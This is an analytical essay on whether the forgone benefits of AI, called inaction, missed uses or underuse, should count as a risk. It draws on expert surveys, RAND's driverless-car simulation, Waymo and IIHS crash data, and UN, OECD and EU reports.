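The experts also rated how vulnerable seven groups were to each risk, and how responsible each group was for addressing it. They considered users and the wider public most vulnerable. They gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies, such as governments, regulators and standards organisations. Saeri and colleagues see an incentive problem, because slowing down to make a system safer benefits everyone but disadvantages the developer that does it. MIT's summary of the study concludes that voluntary action by developers is insufficient and calls for enforceable rules. That inference is reasonable, but the experts didn't compare particular rules.

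The experts judged information, finance and national security to be the most vulnerable of 14 sectors. The information sector includes publishing, broadcasting and telecommunications. Health care also scored highly for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI. Agriculture and manufacturing, which the study grouped together, scored lower, as did hotels and restaurants.

These sector ratings would be a poor guide to the benefits that sectors miss by not using AI. Saeri and colleagues defined vulnerability partly by how much people and operations interact with or depend on AI, and report that sectors using less AI received lower scores. A farm that uses no AI has little exposure to its failures, but it may miss better forecasts of pests and drought, so a ranking of missed benefits could put agriculture much higher.

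### How the list affects the priorities

A government can use the study to decide which risks to investigate first. If it can fund only a few investigations, the experts' answers are a reason to include weapons and cyberattacks, which came near the top both when the experts rated severity and when they named their main concerns. The experts also said who they thought should act. Governments can instead rank risks by an official rule, as China does, but a broad panel of specialists has the advantage of giving reasons that others can examine.

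The study can't show which safeguards are worth adopting, because Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which measures would work, what they would cost or what side effects they would have. They left "pragmatic" safeguards undefined to avoid steering the answers, so one expert may have imagined better security tests and another a ban on some uses. If such a ban also stopped useful medical research, the severity ratings wouldn't reflect that loss.

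Saeri and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk management frameworks, and they cite guidelines from two American agencies that manage dams. The comparison supports taking the harms seriously, but an official deciding whether to close a dam would also want to know how many people depend on its water and electricity.

How a list divides up risks can change which one comes first. Every participant chose up to three of the 24 risks as their greatest concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks led with 26.8%, followed by the concentration of power with 23.5%. Disinformation and influence received 22.1%, and the loss of a shared sense of reality 21.6%. These last two are closely related, and between 22.1% and 43.7% of experts chose at least one of them, depending on how many chose both. If the list had combined them, the combined risk could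 easily have come first without any expert changing their mind.

Leaving a risk out has a larger effect, because experts can't rank something that isn't on the list. So the absence of inaction from the results isn't evidence that the 272 experts thought it unimportant. At least one of them was worried about AI becoming less useful. In a written comment on unfair discrimination by AI, this expert argued that users should bear more responsibility than developers of general-purpose AI, because manufacturers held responsible for knife crime would eventually make only blunt knives.

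Adding inaction to the list wouldn't be enough, as the case of AI welfare shows. That risk was on the list, but none of the ten areas of harm on the severity scale covered harm to AI systems. Experts struggled to rate the risk, and some said their scores reflected confusion about the question. Saeri and colleagues left the results out of their main charts and warned readers not to take the low ratings as a sign that the risk was unimportant.

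Forgone benefits would fit the scale better, which already covers deaths and financial losses, but the experts would need a baseline. One participant raised this problem while rating AI that works less well for some groups, using the example of a formula that estimates kidney function. Some versions overestimate it in certain groups, so those patients are less likely to receive a transplant and more likely to die waiting. The participant asked whether to count all these deaths or compare them with the most plausible alternative, which might be an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance wouldn't cover. A study that asked experts to rate inaction would first have to tell them what people would use in place of AI.

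## Driverless cars and the arguments over counting inaction

If a government keeps driverless cars off the road, people go on driving themselves, and many of them die. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues put American road deaths at 39,345 in 2024, or about 108 a day. Driverless cars are a good test of whether forgone benefits belong among the risks of AI, because both using and refusing them can lead to deaths, and because it is fairly clear what people would do without them, which is hard to say for most uses of AI.

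### RAND's simulation of waiting

In 2017, when companies were still testing small fleets with safety drivers on board, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND asked how safe driverless cars should be before they go on sale. Their report, *The Enemy of Good*, compared three policies: allowing sales once the cars were 10% safer than the average human driver, waiting until they were 75% safer, or waiting until they were 90% safer, which some people would call nearly perfect.

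Kalra and Groves (2017) describe the model behind the comparison in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*. It calculates the number of road deaths each year with and without driverless cars under a given set of assumptions, and doesn't predict the future. The assumptions cover how widely the cars spread, whether they make people travel more, how safe they are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade them. According to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), the researchers examined 500 possible futures. They assumed that the software learns from experience, so a large fleet on public roads improves faster than a small test fleet.

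Releasing the cars at 10% saved more lives than waiting in nearly all of these futures in the short term, and in every one in the long term. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) put the difference at thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. RAND also published two examples that run for 50 years:

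| | Release when 10% safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars become nearly perfect | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release makes driverless cars nearly perfect only five years sooner, but it puts them on sale twenty years sooner. Because people replace their cars slowly, the earlier start in sales probably explains most of the 520,000 extra lives saved. The first example also assumes that, without driverless cars, road deaths would rise as Americans travelled more, so there are more lives to save.

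Kalra and Groves had reservations about recommending the 10% threshold, for which their study is often cited. They thought it might be too permissive because people have little tolerance for mistakes by machines, and suggested that a middle ground might save the most lives. Kalra warned that a backlash after one bad crash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was president of a company developing autonomous vehicles, and states that neither he nor his employers influenced the report, which went through peer review.

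The early release in the example never happened, and nobody could buy such a car in 2020. That year Waymo, a driverless taxi company that began as a Google project, opened its service to the public in Phoenix and drove about 74,000 miles there without a human driver. Federal guidelines were voluntary in 2017, so a national rule requiring near perfection can't explain the slow start. Regulation doesn't cause the deaths that occur because the technology isn't ready, though it is easy to blame regulation for them.

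### Crash data from driverless fleets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's *Safety Impact* compares their crashes with those that police recorded for human drivers in the same areas. To make the comparison fairer, the company leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because about 32% of them go unreported.

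On this comparison, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% less frequent, but that figure is based on very few events. Waymo had 3 such crashes, and human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

Waymo has an interest in the result, so an outside check is valuable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provide one in *Rise of the machines*, written for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government, while human drivers often don't report real crashes. The three researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%.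 Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024.

A third analysis, by the reinsurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo, used insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) is one of the papers that report its results.

| Analysis | Driverless miles | Comparison group | Reduction, with 95% confidence interval |
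|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Human drivers in the same areas | Injury crashes 82% (about 79–85%); serious injury or death 95% (about 85–99%) |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Human drivers in the same cities and years | All crashes worth reporting 68% (60–75%); injury crashes 81% (68–89%) |
| Swiss Re with Waymo | 25.3 million | All insured drivers; drivers of newer cars | Injury claims 92%; 90% (both statistically significant) |

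A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. The intervals in Waymo's row follow from its crash counts if one treats the human rate as exact. They don't account for errors in the comparison, such as a wrong estimate of how many crashes people fail to report.

One reason for the low injury figures is that the taxis are often empty, as they were in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82%. The results also varied by city, and Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, they found a rate 3% higher than that of human drivers.

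None of these analyses can show that driverless cars reduce deaths. Human drivers in the IIHS study had about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have had about one in Waymo's 50 million miles, so the absence of fatal crashes in that period is weak evidence. Even 271 million miles would produce only about six at the human rate, and Waymo doesn't yet test deaths separately. Kalra and Paddock warned in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that demonstrating reliability on deaths and injuries might take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions.

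The results also apply only to Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that without mileage from Waymo's competitors, nobody can tell how often their vehicles crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports crashes, but can compare only crash types, not rates. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance.

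There is good evidence that one company's taxis cause fewer injuries than human drivers on the streets where they operate. But their record is little evidence for or against RAND's most permissive policy, because the reduction in injury crashes is closer to 75% or 90% than to 10%.

### The case for counting deaths from delay

Delaying the introduction of safer cars can kill people, just as introducing faulty ones can. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes a neurosurgeon who compares driverless cars to a medical trial that researchers end early because the treatment works so well that it would be unethical to keep giving other patients a placebo. The neurosurgeon thinks the crash data are now that strong and sees a duty to expand the use of driverless cars quickly.

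Schneier contrasts this with the view of someone who co-wrote *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book* and also appeals to medicine. If a new drug killed people during a trial, its maker couldn't justify continuing by arguing that cancer patients would have died anyway. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because researchers who test a cancer drug expect deaths and look at whether treated patients die more often than the others. The neurosurgeon's comparison also has gaps. Waymo hasn't yet shown a reduction in deaths. Patients in a trial also agree to take part, while pedestrians haven't agreed to the risk from driverless taxis, though they haven't agreed to the risk from drunk drivers either.

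Officials have reasons to overlook deaths from delay. The victims of a dangerous product that a regulator approved can be identified, and they have families and lawyers, but the people a delayed product would have saved usually never find out. Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration have argued that its officials therefore learn to fear approving a bad drug much more than delaying a good one. This criticism dates from the 1970s, when the pharmacologist William Wardell compared American drug approvals with British ones and drew attention to a "drug lag".

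The people killed by airbags are easier to identify than the people saved by them. Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, cite estimates that airbags had caused 320 deaths in the United States by 2009 and saved 50,457 lives between 1975 and 2017. Investigators could examine each death, but the number of lives saved comes from a statistical model, and few survivors can be sure that an airbag saved them.

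The same thing has happened with driverless cars. Teoh and colleagues observe that two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down whole programmes. One was the fatal Uber crash of 2018. In the other, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023. Waymo tried to count the beneficiaries too, announcing in September 2026 that at least 841 people had avoided injury. No one can name these people, because the figure comes from comparing the crashes that happened with an estimate of those that would have happened otherwise.

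The drug-lag argument explains why officials might be too cautious, but it doesn't show that they were in any given case. Companies, by contrast, are under pressure to be less cautious, as Uber's engineers were when they switched off the emergency brake.

An official can't avoid the problem by always taking the cautious option, either. A strong precautionary principle forbids any step that might cause serious harm until somebody proves it safe. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that such a principle forbids everything, including doing nothing. It rules out driverless cars because one might kill someone, but it also rules out leaving the roads to human drivers, who certainly will kill someone. According to Sunstein, the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others, often the familiar ones.

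Defenders of precaution can fall back on a narrower rule, such as one that applies only to irreversible harm or one that places the burden of proof on whoever introduces a new danger. A German ethics commission chose something like the second version in 2017. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, quote its rule that a state may license automated driving only if it promises less harm than human driving. The manufacturer must prove this, but deaths under human driving still count because they help set the level of harm that automated driving must stay below. The rule therefore takes account of inaction without listing it as a separate risk.

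### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

Many people believe that killing someone is worse than letting someone die. A company that puts a driverless car on the road may kill a pedestrian, while a regulator who keeps the car off the road at worst fails to prevent deaths that human drivers cause. If the moral difference is large, it would be wrong to subtract one kind of death from the other.

A regulator who bans a safer driverless car does more than fail to help. At least if passengers want to use the car and the company is ready to provide it, the regulator is closer to someone who stops a willing rescuer from saving a drowning child, which many people would consider worse than walking past the child. A government that merely declines to subsidise driverless cars is closer to the person who walks past.

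The distinction also can't justify ignoring deaths from delay, only giving them less weight. Suppose a death that driverless cars cause counts *w* times as much as a death that a regulator fails to prevent. If the cars would reduce deaths by a share *s*, there would be 1 − *s* deaths with driverless cars for every death under human driving. Releasing them is better only if *w*(1 − *s*) is less than 1, so *s* must be greater than 1 − 1/*w*.

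| Weight of a death that the cars cause (*w*) | Reduction in deaths needed (*s*) |
|---|---|
| 1 | Any reduction |
| 2 | More than 50% |
| 5 | More than 80% |
| 10 | More than 90% |

RAND's most permissive policy fails this test once *w* reaches about 1.11, so it depends on treating the two kinds of death almost equally. A 90% reduction in deaths passes unless *w* is 10 or more. Someone who takes the distinction fairly seriously could therefore reject the 10% threshold and still accept cars that are much safer than human drivers. Public opinion may be close to this position. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 survey in which people would tolerate automated cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, a reduction of 75–80%, but broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement. The answers may reflect distrust of machines as much as a moral judgement.

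The formula overstates the harm driverless cars cause, because it attributes every death in a crash involving one to the car, even if a human driver caused the crash by running into a stationary taxi. In the IIHS study, researchers judged that the taxi wasn't the main contributor in 54 of the 64 Waymo crashes.

The objection is strongest when a company releases cars that are still worse than human drivers so that the cars can learn. Koopman and Widen describe an argument that the lives saved later would justify the extra deaths now, but consider it ethically controversial because current road users bear a risk for the benefit of future ones. RAND's simulation doesn't depend on this argument, because under all three of its policies the cars are already safer than the average driver when they go on sale.

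### Which human driver, and which trip?

The size of a forgone benefit depends on the baseline, which people can disagree about. Whether a car is "safer than a human driver" depends on which human, in which car, on which road. Koopman and Widen note that in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. A company could make its cars look very safe by driving them on quiet streets in good weather and comparing them with the national average.

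The vehicle also affects the comparison. In a hypothetical example from Koopman and Widen, automated cars have 10% fewer deaths, but the whole improvement comes from automatic emergency braking, which most older cars lack. The driving computer makes the car more dangerous, and the benefit of the braking system hides this. Buyers could get a larger benefit by driving themselves in a car with automatic emergency braking. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy".

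Swiss Re's figures help to answer this objection for Waymo. Waymo's taxis had 92% fewer injury claims than insured drivers overall, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, which tend to have better safety equipment. The difference of two percentage points hardly matters when the reduction is so large. If the reduction were 10%, the same kind of adjustment could remove much of it.

Choosing which human drivers to compare driverless cars with is harder than choosing which vehicles. Average human crash rates include crashes by drivers who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Teoh and colleagues distinguish between comparing driverless cars with how people actually drive and comparing them with how well a person could drive, and they regard both as legitimate. An official deciding whether to allow driverless taxis in a city next year needs the first comparison, because drunk drivers will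 still be on the road. The second is more useful for deciding whether a particular crash was excusable.

The baseline, the death rate from human driving, may also change. Scanlon and colleagues report that American road deaths fell from 3.35 per 100 million miles in 1976 to 1.20 in 2024, without driverless cars. Someone in 1976 who estimated how many lives would be lost by waiting fifty years for driverless cars, and assumed that human driving would stay equally dangerous, would have considerably overestimated the number. Lower speed limits, better roads and stricter enforcement could reduce the rate further. Waymo replies that society can have both these measures and driverless cars, since private investors pay for the cars. That is a good reason not to treat them as alternatives, but if the other measures succeeded, driverless cars would still have fewer deaths to prevent.

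Finally, the benefit depends on what each trip replaces. In estimating 841 fewer injury crashes, Waymo in effect assumes that a human would otherwise have driven every one of its miles. Some passengers might have taken a train, walked or stayed at home. If only half of Waymo's miles replaced human driving, the reduction would be about 330 crashes. If fewer than about 18% did, the taxis would have added crashes, because their injury rate is 18% of the human one. Even a small rise in total driving adds crashes if the new taxi miles replace no human ones, so Waymo is using the wrong test when it argues that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% before crashes increased.

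That last possibility seems unlikely for a taxi service, since many of its customers would probably have driven or hailed a human driver. Still, anyone seriously estimating forgone benefits has to state what the passengers would have done instead. Counting the observed harms doesn't require this assumption, but judging whether driverless cars made the roads more dangerous does, so the baseline is a problem for both sides.

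### Exaggeration and double counting

Crash reports document the harms from driverless cars, but the benefits lost to delay have to be forecast, and forecasts are easier to inflate. Advocates often point out that human error plays a part in more than 90% of crashes, but IIHS researchers who looked at the kinds of error involved concluded that driverless cars would almost certainly have avoided only about 34% of crashes, Streetsblog (2020) reported. To prevent more, designers would have to put safety ahead of what riders prefer.

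Six years later, the same institute found that Waymo's taxis had 68% fewer crashes. The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing, but the lower forecast now looks too pessimistic for Waymo, which designs its cars to keep to the speed limit. Forecasts of benefits can therefore be wrong in either direction, as can forecasts of harm. Two terrible crashes are weak evidence of how often an entire industry's cars will crash.

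Koopman and Widen point out that the same software drives every car in a fleet, so one faulty update could cause many severe crashes before the company withdrew it. Human drivers don't all develop the same fault at once. Even a good safety record from ordinary days can't show how likely such a failure is, and a forecast of lives saved that simply extends Waymo's current crash rate leaves it out.

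It seems reasonable to hold claims about the danger of driverless cars and claims about the harm of delaying them to the same standard: published data, a stated comparison group and analysis by someone who doesn't sell the product. American regulators can't yet apply this standard to most companies because they require reports of crashes but not of mileage. Without mileage, they can't calculate how dangerous a company's cars are or how much harm a delay would cause. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month and location. The evidence is weaker still for claims about the risk of a country falling behind, and critics worry that this fear feeds a race.

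Even an accurate estimate can mislead if it is counted twice. A cost-benefit analysis of driverless cars already counts the deaths they would prevent as a benefit. Suppose human drivers would cause 100 deaths over a certain distance and a new driverless model would cause 150. The model would fail the analysis because it would cause more deaths than it prevented. But if an official also counts the 100 deaths as a "risk of delay", the model appears to have 200 deaths in its favour and is approved, even though it would cause 50% more deaths than human drivers.

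Double counting is an avoidable bookkeeping mistake. Many risk registers have no column for benefits, so officials will overlook the deaths caused by delay unless those deaths have their own entry. If the same official will also read a full cost-benefit analysis, the entry is redundant and could lead them to count the deaths twice. The objection therefore affects where officials should record forgone benefits, but it is not a reason to leave them out.

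### Who gains and who gets hurt

A lower death toll can hide a shift of danger from one group to another. Koopman and Widen quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who imagines a driverless car that kills 1,000 fewer people inside cars but 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives overall, yet Goodall thinks it may be unacceptable. Koopman and Widen imagine a more extreme case, in which road deaths fall by half but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. They doubt the public would accept either outcome, and cite a European Commission report's position that no category of road user should face more danger than before.

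Waymo's figures show no such transfer so far. Its cars had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would have had, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. The IIHS study counted only three crashes with cyclists, too few to confirm Waymo's figure for them. The study's result is compatible with a reduction of more than 60% or a rate almost four times that of human drivers. Waymo's own count covers more than five times as many miles and includes 9 injury crashes with cyclists, where human drivers would have had about 65. Smaller groups could still fare worse without either dataset showing it. In 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation after a Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. One crash can't establish a pattern, but investigators can still look for a fault that engineers could fix.

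Someone who wants to count inaction can accept all this and add a condition that no group may end up worse off. In Goodall's example, however, the condition would lead to 900 more deaths on balance, and those people didn't choose to bear the danger either. Current roads also distribute harm unfairly, because a sober pedestrian can die for a drunk driver's convenience. Before insisting on the condition, a regulator could ask whether the company can protect the pedestrians by changing the software. This might save both groups, even though the totals make a choice between them look unavoidable.

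### Is delay "a form of murder"?

Marc Andreessen, a technology venture capitalist, made the most extreme claim about inaction in an October 2023 manifesto. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths are a form of murder if AI that was held back could have prevented them. TechSpot's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto* reports that the causes of death he had in mind included car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire.

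The charge of murder fails if taken literally, because murder normally requires an intention to kill or at least to do serious harm, and an official who delays a car for fear that it will kill people intends the opposite. The official might still be negligent or wrong. Andreessen's argument also requires that every slowdown causes deaths, but a pause to repair a dangerous fault may prevent them. Even in RAND's simulation, early release wasn't better in every short-term scenario. Kalra's warning about a backlash also supports this objection, since a company that hurries may provoke a much longer delay than the one it avoided.

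The principle also applies to people Andreessen presumably didn't mean to accuse. If failing to prevent a preventable death is murder, then an investor who funds a photo-sharing app instead of road safety is a murderer, and so is a government that leaves a speed limit too high. A reply in Fortune (2023) raises the question of the lives that AI could end. By Andreessen's reasoning, a developer who releases an unsafe system too early would be at least as guilty as a regulator who holds back a safe one. The developer would also have a more direct part in the deaths.

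"AI" is too broad a category for this argument. A rule that slows the release of chatbots doesn't keep driverless taxis off the road, and licensing those taxis doesn't advance vaccine research. Fortune asked whether anyone was seriously calling for AI to slow down in science and medicine, and 404 Media accused Andreessen of attacking a straw man. Slowing the most capable general systems would delay some medical uses too, so the concern about medicine has more substance than Fortune suggests. But the harm from slowing those systems would have to be estimated for them specifically, and the number of road deaths doesn't measure it.

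Driverless taxis show how far the rhetoric can differ from such an estimate. If American officials had banned Waymo's service from the beginning, human drivers covering the same 271 million miles would have had about six fatal crashes at the rates in the IIHS study. The ban would have added at most that many fatal crashes so far, even if Waymo's cars had none. It would also have added up to 841 injury crashes, 55 of them with serious injuries or deaths. RAND's figure of hundreds of thousands of lives covers decades in which driverless cars spread to most American roads, including the motorways and snowy regions missing from Waymo's record.

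A weaker version of Andreessen's claim is much easier to defend. If officials have good evidence that a particular system prevents deaths, and they block it even though it poses no comparable danger, they bear some responsibility for the people who die. For Waymo's taxis on the streets where they already operate, the evidence on injuries is strong enough that a regulator who wanted to ban them would owe the public an explanation.

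## The United Nations and the European Union: missed uses and underuse

Waymo publishes enough data for outsiders to estimate the benefits that would be lost if its taxis were banned. Nobody has comparable figures for most uses of AI, but international bodies have still named forgone benefits as a danger. A United Nations (UN) advisory body calls them "missed uses", and the European Parliament's website has called the "underuse" of AI a major threat. The European Union's main AI law nevertheless defines risk only in terms of harm, and benefits factor into it in only a few places.

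### Missed uses at the United Nations

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, defines missed uses as failing to take advantage of AI's benefits and share them because people don't trust AI or lack what they need to use it, such as capacity or effective governance. The UN Secretary-General set up the body in October 2023 to recommend how countries should govern AI together. Its members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and served in a personal capacity.

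In its interim report of December 2023, the body had attributed missed uses to a different cause, "an excess of caution", and used schools as its example. Educational AI may threaten pupils' privacy and reduce teachers' control over their work. But hundreds of millions of pupils lack good educational resources, so keeping the technology out of schools has drawbacks too.

An overcautious education ministry could approve the software, but approval wouldn't help a school without electricity. The final report doesn't explain why the body changed its diagnosis, though most of the report's evidence concerns shortages. None of the world's 100 leading high-performance computing clusters is in a developing country. This is a rough measure, because most high-performance clusters lack the chips that advanced AI needs. Between 2018 and 2023, foundations, most of them American, gave only 10% of their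 grants for AI projects on development goals to organisations based in low- or middle-income countries. Those countries received 25% of private investment in such projects, but more than 90% of that went to China.

Three of the body's seven recommendations answer the problem of missed uses directly:

| Recommendation | What it would provide |
|---|---|
| Capacity development network | Training, computing power, data and places to test AI, through centres affiliated with the UN |
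| Global fund for AI | Money and donated resources for countries that can't obtain these things themselves |
| Global AI data framework | Common rules for sharing training data, and trusts that hold data on behalf of others |

Suppose a university team wants to build a tool that recognises crop diseases and answers farmers in their own language. The network could train the team and the fund could pay for computing time. The data framework addresses cases where useful photographs exist but nobody has used them, which the body calls a missed use of data, and cases where there is too little text in the language, which it calls missing data. The body wants the fund to "put a floor under the AI divide", but it doesn't promise access to the most advanced computing, which even rich countries struggle to obtain.

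None of this would help much if the obstacle were an overcautious official. The body's other recommendations come closest to addressing that problem. It proposed a scientific panel to publish quarterly digests on where AI could serve development, and a twice-yearly policy dialogue, with one meeting focusing more on opportunities and the other more on risks.

Governments acted on these two first. They adopted the Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement on digital cooperation, by consensus in September 2024, according to a timeline from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. The General Assembly then established the panel and the dialogue in August 2025. The fund, which is the main remedy for missed uses and needs far more money than the other two, has been slower. In February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres was still calling on donors to create one, with a target of $3 billion.

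Naming missed uses also had little effect on how the body measured risk. Its final report sorts risks by who or what is vulnerable, and lists "underuse of AI" next to overuse among the risks to the economy. In May 2024 the UN asked 348 experts from 68 countries how worried they were about 14 areas of harm. The organisers based these areas on an earlier version of the same list but didn't include underuse, just as the MIT study didn't include inaction. The most common concern, shared by 78% of the experts, was damage to the reliability of information. The UN asked roughly 120 experts about AI's opportunities in a separate exercise, so the answers can't show whether experts consider missed uses more serious than harms such as disinformation.

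### Inaction as the OECD's fifth risk

The OECD gives inaction a more prominent place. *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey*, the opening chapter of its 2025 report *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, identifies five types of risk in government use of AI: ethical risks, operational risks, exclusion, public resistance and "risks of inaction". The last includes "government delays in using AI to yield positive benefits". Such delays can widen the gap between what governments and companies can do, and can lead to costs that successful adoption would have avoided. An OECD (2025) press release repeated both points.

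"Inaction" can mean using too little AI or regulating it too little, and the first could lead to the second. The OECD argues that governments that fall behind in using AI may also fall behind in their ability to regulate it. For example, a tax office that has never bought an AI system may have few staff who could judge a company's claims about one.

The OECD offers little evidence of how much harm inaction does. It relies mainly on a 2014 statement from Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which attributed "unnecessary deaths and costs" to slow adoption, and asserts that the conclusion still holds. The OECD's later report *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) has more concrete examples, including Alice, a Brazilian system that checks public purchases for fraud and errors. In 2023 Alice analysed nearly 191,000 purchases and triggered 203 audits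 of contracts worth the equivalent of €4.15 billion. It also helped cut audit processing time from 400 days to 8. A government that could run such a system but delays adopting it presumably has slower audits in the meantime.

These are hand-picked successes, however, and few governments know whether their own systems work as well. Only 10 of 36 OECD countries reported measuring any effect of AI in government, although half said that evidence of potential savings informed their decisions to adopt it. Without such measurements, a government's experience with AI is a poor basis for estimating what slower adopters have lost.

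The same survey casts some doubt on the OECD's complaint that governments focus disproportionately on preventing harm, because it found that using AI was more common than checking it. Governments in 35 of the 36 countries used AI in at least one area. The share using it for internal processes rose from 70% in 2023 to 86% in 2025, and for public services from 67% to 75%, though the two surveys covered slightly different countries. Only 14 of the 36 required a risk assessment before deployment, and 11 carried out audits afterwards.

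A country counts as a user even if it has only one system, so the figures may hide a lot of underuse. The OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government* reports that many projects never get beyond a pilot. Risk aversion is one reason, but so are a lack of skills, poor access to data, a shortage of practical guidance and outdated computer systems. The OECD's *Enablers, guardrails and engagement for unlocking trustworthy AI* therefore recommends investment and training as well as safeguards and public consultation.

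The five risks also overlap, so the same loss can be counted twice. If the public objects to an AI service and the government drops it, an official could record the loss under both public resistance and inaction. Exclusion can also be a forgone benefit. When Norway automated child benefit, most families began to receive it without applying. Others, disproportionately people with low incomes, still had to apply by hand, so they did not gain from a system their government was already using.

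### How an opportunity cost became a "major threat"

In Europe, the usual word is "underuse", which a group of philosophers and lawyers helped to introduce. Josh Cowls and Luciano Floridi set out the idea in *Prolegomena to a White Paper on an Ethical Framework* (2018). They described four opportunities that AI offers society, four matching risks from overusing or misusing it, and, separately, the opportunity costs of underusing it. Later that year, Floridi and a larger group developed this scheme for AI4People, a European project on the ethics of AI.

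The AI4People paper restricted underuse to cases where people hold back for the wrong reasons, such as ignorance, misplaced fear or an excessive reaction to a real problem. Its examples were heavy-handed regulation, underinvestment and a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops. A hospital that rejects an unreliable diagnostic tool isn't underusing AI by this definition. Anyone who claims that AI is underused therefore has to show that the reason for holding back was bad.

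The language became stronger as others took up the idea. Atomium-EISMD, the institute that hosted the project, calls underuse an "overarching risk" in *AI4People's Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society*. In September 2020, Wired-Gov's *Artificial intelligence* republished a European Parliament article that went further. In another reprint, *Artificial intelligence threats and opportunities*, the article states that underuse "is considered as a major threat", without saying who considers it one.

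People often cite this phrase as the Parliament's view, but it comes from an explanatory article for the general public that members never voted on. The shared vocabulary suggests, but does not prove, that AI4People influenced the article. Descriptions of underuse changed from an opportunity cost to a major threat in about two years, and nobody seems to have measured underuse in that time.

The article warned that underuse could mean poor implementation of programmes such as the EU's Green Deal, economic stagnation, fewer possibilities for people and the loss of competitive advantage. Losing competitive advantage is an ordinary loss to foreign rivals, while the others are mostly benefits that Europeans would never receive. Rivalry was more prominent when members of the Parliament voted on AI policy in May 2022. According to a summary of the European Parliament's *Report on Artificial Intelligence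 in a Digital Age* (2022), they adopted a resolution that described the EU as lagging behind China and the United States, by 495 votes to 34 with 102 abstentions. They feared that others, often undemocratic, would set technical standards with little European input.

The various bodies also disagree about what causes the problem, and in particular whether regulation does:

| Source | Term | Main causes | Is regulation a cause? |
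|---|---|---|---|
| AI4People paper, 2018 | Underuse | Fear, ignorance, underinvestment, public backlash | Yes, if heavy-handed or misconceived |
| European Parliament article, 2020 | Underuse | Distrust, poor infrastructure, lack of initiative, low investment, fragmented digital markets | Not mentioned |
| UN interim report, 2023 | Missed uses | Excess of caution | Not by name |
| UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, 2024 | Missed uses | Distrust, lack of capacity | Yes, if governance is ineffective |
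| OECD, 2025 | Risk of inaction | Lack of skills and data, risk aversion, old computer systems | Yes, if inflexible or ambiguous |

Someone who wants to loosen the rules on AI can therefore find support in only some of these documents. The UN's final report supports nearly the opposite conclusion, since it predicts that better governance will increase the use of AI.

### What does underuse cost in health care?

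The most detailed attempt to apply the idea to one sector is *The underuse of AI in the health sector*, by Pagallo, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2023). Ugo Pagallo, a legal scholar in Turin, had also worked on the AI4People paper. He and his colleagues assume that underuse exists and ask only how much it costs. They define the cost as the gains in productivity and quality that a health system would make with AI, minus the price of buying and maintaining the technology.

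That is a sensible definition, but the figures they offer don't fit it. Some of them also appear in an earlier article, *The Good, the Bad, and the Invisible with Its Opportunity Costs* (Pagallo and Durante, 2022).

| Figure | What it describes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2% of Italy's GDP | Cost of underusing AI in Italian health care | Comes from Pagallo's own 2022 book; neither article shows the calculation |
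| More than 90% | People arriving at Italian emergency departments who should have stayed at home | Same book; doesn't show that AI would have kept them at home |
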